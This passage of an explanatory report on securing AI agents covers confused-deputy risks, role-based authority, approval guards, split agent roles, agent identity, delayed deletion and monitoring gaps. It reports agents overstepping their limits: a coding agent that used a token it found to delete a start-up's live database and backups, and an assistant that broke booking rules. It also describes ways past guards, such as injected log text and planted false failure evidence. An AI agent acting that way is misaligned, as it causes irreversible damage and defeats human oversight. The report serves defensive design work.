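Hardy explains why adding a check to the compiler would not have been a good fix. Refusing to write in other folders would disable a useful feature. Refusing to write anywhere in SYSX would block people entitled to write there. Refusing to write only to the billing file would leave other sensitive files exposed, and somebody would have to update the compiler for each new one. The compiler's code was correct when written and became unsafe only when the engineers added the extra permission.

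The compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its own permission for SYSX, and it could not specify which to use for a given file. Tymshare added a way to choose between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, by which he meant references that both identify a file and authorise the holder to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of its name. A user without access to the billing records would have no capability for them to give.

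An AI agent is in a similar position when it receives the name of a file, server or account as text and acts on it with its own authority. The agent's problem is harder in that a model can treat text from a web page as the user's request, whereas the compiler could always identify which file name the user had supplied.

### Users with different rights

The confused deputy problem becomes common when many people share one agent. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other security agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, describes an agent that installs security updates and can write to any file. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to install an update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it, although the employee could be trying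 to hide something.

Under Microsoft's rule for its shared Azure agent, the environment may narrow the caller's authority, but the agent must never widen it. The system applies the caller's role before the model starts reasoning.

| Role | What the person may do | What the role does not include |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | Observe the agent | Directing it |
| User | Chat with the agent | Changing behaviour it shares with others |
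| Operator | Manage shared tools and settings | Approving highly privileged actions |
| Administrator | Approve those actions or delegate the authority | |

The user's role determines which memories the agent can access, which tools the system loads, which resources the sandbox can reach, which credentials the proxy may add and which actions need approval. Someone who cannot restart the billing server directly therefore cannot do it through the agent, a shared connector or shared memory.

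In the firewall example, the rule would stop the deletion because the employee has no right to delete the logs. It would not stop the deletion if an administrator carelessly made the same request, or if hostile text misled the agent during an administrator's session, because the session would have that right.

Even when an agent only reads records, it can combine several sources into an answer more sensitive than any one of them. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST draft, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how a system should decide whether the user may see the combined result.

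### Approval by operation, target and evidence

Some runs also have no caller whose role the system can check, such as when an alert starts the agent at night. Permission for each action must then depend on something else.

Microsoft currently restricts agents in production by type of operation, requiring approval for every change and blocking deletions. This is safe but crude, because restarting a disposable test machine requires the same approval as shutting down one that customers depend on.

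Microsoft is still building a replacement, which it describes as the least settled part of its design. A separate guard, outside the agent's reasoning loop, will score each proposed action on three things:

- The operation: a restart is usually less serious than a deallocation.
- The target: a test machine matters less than a critical part of a live service.
- The evidence: a confirmed failure justifies more than a check that is missing or that the model invented.

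Low-risk actions supported by current evidence will proceed, and the rest will wait for a person to decide. For example, the agent could restart an unresponsive test server if two monitoring systems both showed that it had failed. In the deallocation incident, the two missing checks would have sent the decision to a person, provided the command had to pass through the guard.

The guard's decisions will depend on the quality of its evidence. An attacker who can write to a log can plant a false report of a failure. Microsoft wants the evidence corroborated, but a second source helps only if the attacker cannot also write to it. Microsoft's account gives no error rates for the guard.

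The Permit.io article suggests fixed tiers instead. The agent can read automatically, edits must stay within set limits, merging or deploying code requires a person, and the system refuses destructive commands by default. Fixed tiers are easier to build and audit than a guard that weighs evidence, but they would not have distinguished a justified deallocation from the mistaken one. The article also recommends that each approval cover one request and lapse if the details change before the request runs, so that an approval for one server can't authorise the same action on another.

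The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners similarly recommend classifying actions by their impact, likelihood and reversibility. A system's designers or operators, never the agent, should decide when an action needs approval. The agencies want human checks on actions such as resetting systems, sending data out and deleting critical records. They suggest having several agents approve moderate-stakes actions, and adding a person for high-stakes ones. However, agents that use the same model may make the same mistake, so their agreement may add little protection.

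### Separate identities for reading and writing

A company can also give one agent permission to investigate and another permission to make changes. The agencies call these roles Reader and Actuator, with an Orchestrator to coordinate them.

During an outage, a Reader might search the logs and propose restarting a server. The Actuator would hold the credential for restarts, but it would not read the logs and would accept only a short request naming the server. An instruction injected into a log could still influence the proposal, but it could not make the Reader restart anything or add a command to the request.

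This protection fails if the Actuator accepts everything the Reader sends without checking it. Anthropic warns that developers may trust their own agents' output more than the raw data those agents read, so an injected instruction can be trusted more once one agent passes it to another. The Actuator should check each proposal as it would any untrusted input. Anthropic also notes that a company can deploy an agent with read-only database access much more widely than one that can change live data.

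Each agent also needs an identity separate from its user's. NIST's *Back to the Future*, published in August 2026, criticises the common practice of giving agents their users' passwords and accounts. The agent can then do everything the user can, and no one can tell from the records which of them acted. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, linked to the person or system operating it. Anthropic has not decided whether an agent should have its own identity or act as an extension of its user, and expects the answer may be a mixture of the two.

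Misuse can be hard to spot even when an agent has its own identity. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an attacker takes over a minor tool used by a purchasing agent and exploits the agent's excessive rights to change contracts and approve payments. In the logs, this looks like a trusted agent doing its normal work. Microsoft therefore also wants the record of each important action to include who asked for it, what it affected, what data it carried, what evidence supported it and whose authority it used. The agencies add that agents should have no write access to logs and any request to delete a log should require human approval.

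### Delayed deletion and separate backups

Since some wrong actions will get through, the damage also depends on whether people can undo them. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental companies. The same request also deleted the backups stored with the database, and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

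The agent was working in the coding program Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6. According to Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, the agent found a long-lived token on disk and sent a valid deletion request. Railway's website kept deleted data for 48 hours, but its API, which the agent used, deleted data at once. Railway recovered the database and changed the API to apply the same 48-hour delay. It is also reassessing how narrowly it can limit its tokens, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*.

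Delaying permanent deletion makes a mistaken deletion recoverable, provided that somebody notices in time and the agent cannot shorten the delay. A 48-hour delay is too short if an agent deletes data on Friday evening and nobody looks until Monday.

The delay also covers only deletions that go through Railway. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a Railway customer, docrocket-mad, asks for help after a command inside a live database deleted its contents. Such a command goes to the database software, so a delay in Railway's API would not apply to it. The customer cites Railway's explanation that it had restored PocketOS from off-site "disaster backups", which Railway keeps separately from the backups customers set up.

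Jarmak's general rule is to keep the means of recovery outside the area that one failure can destroy. A company can let an agent create backups but store them under another account, so that the agent cannot reach or obtain any credential that can delete them. Jarmak warns that a recovery procedure can pass its test even if it relies on credentials that would let a thief destroy the backups. Staff should therefore test restoring the backups without any of the agent's credentials.

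Backups cannot recall a leaked file or a payment, and restoring an old copy loses any work done since. Smaller actions can be irreversible too. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not put them back. Before giving an agent a tool, a developer can check which of the tool's operations can be reversed and require approval for the rest.

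### What isolation hides from security staff

Somebody has to notice a harmful action before it can be undone, and strong isolation can make noticing it harder. Many companies run endpoint detection and response software on employees' computers to monitor programs and files for signs of an attack. When business customers evaluated Claude Cowork, their security staff asked why this software could not monitor the agent's actions. Anthropic explained that the virtual machine confining the agent also keeps the monitoring software out. The whole virtual machine appears as a single program to software on the host.

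Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not live monitoring. Administrators can use the logs to help explain a deletion, but not to interrupt it. This falls short of the agencies' recommendation to monitor an agent's internal operations as well as its inputs and outputs, with live alerts or pauses when something looks unusual.

A company could install monitoring software inside the virtual machine, but an agent that took control of the guest system could interfere with it. A log of requests kept by the outside proxy is harder to tamper with, but it misses changes to files that stay inside the machine. Using both would record more of the agent's activity than either alone. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that detailed agent logs can be very large and repetitive, so collecting more of them does not guarantee that anyone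 will find the important event.

Isolation also makes an agent less useful. Adam and colleagues point out that a container or virtual machine confines an agent's useful changes along with its harmful ones. Each route developers add to get the useful changes out, such as a shared folder or a connection to GitHub, gives the agent another permitted action it can misuse.

### What official guidance advises

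Besides recommending controls, the six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that do not involve sensitive information, and never to give agents broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. They recommend starting with limited access, extending it gradually and reducing it after failures. They also advise organisations to consider simpler solutions, including dropping a low-value process.

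Some companies already use agents for more than this advice allows. Microsoft's agent works on live cloud services, and Anthropic's developers give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. The agencies are cautious because they consider security practices, tests and standards for agents still immature. Anthropic argues, in effect, that the disadvantages of not using capable agents are growing, and that firm limits on the damage can justify wider use. The billing repair falls between the two positions because the code is private but a person can review the change before it affects customers. For work like this, the agencies' detailed advice on approval, separate roles and reversibility is more useful than their general restriction to low-risk tasks.

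NIST's work on agent identity is at an earlier stage. In a draft published in February 2026, Booth and colleagues ask how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict which actions an agent will need, how an agent should prove that it is acting for a particular person, and how to link an action to the human who approved it. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the draft received more than 600 formal responses.

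NIST's August article addresses part of this problem with existing methods, such as short-lived tokens limited to one service and tied to a key. It warns against relying too heavily on human approval. It also warns that an agent that can ask its user for more information could ask for a password, much as Microsoft's agent once asked a researcher to complete a login.

The project should eventually produce a practice guide based on systems that NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, builds from commercial products. The centre has released a summary of the comments and is still collecting feedback, according to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the draft used "AI". The centre has not yet produced a draft project description. The first phase will focus on agents that companies run themselves and exclude external agents from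 untrusted sources.
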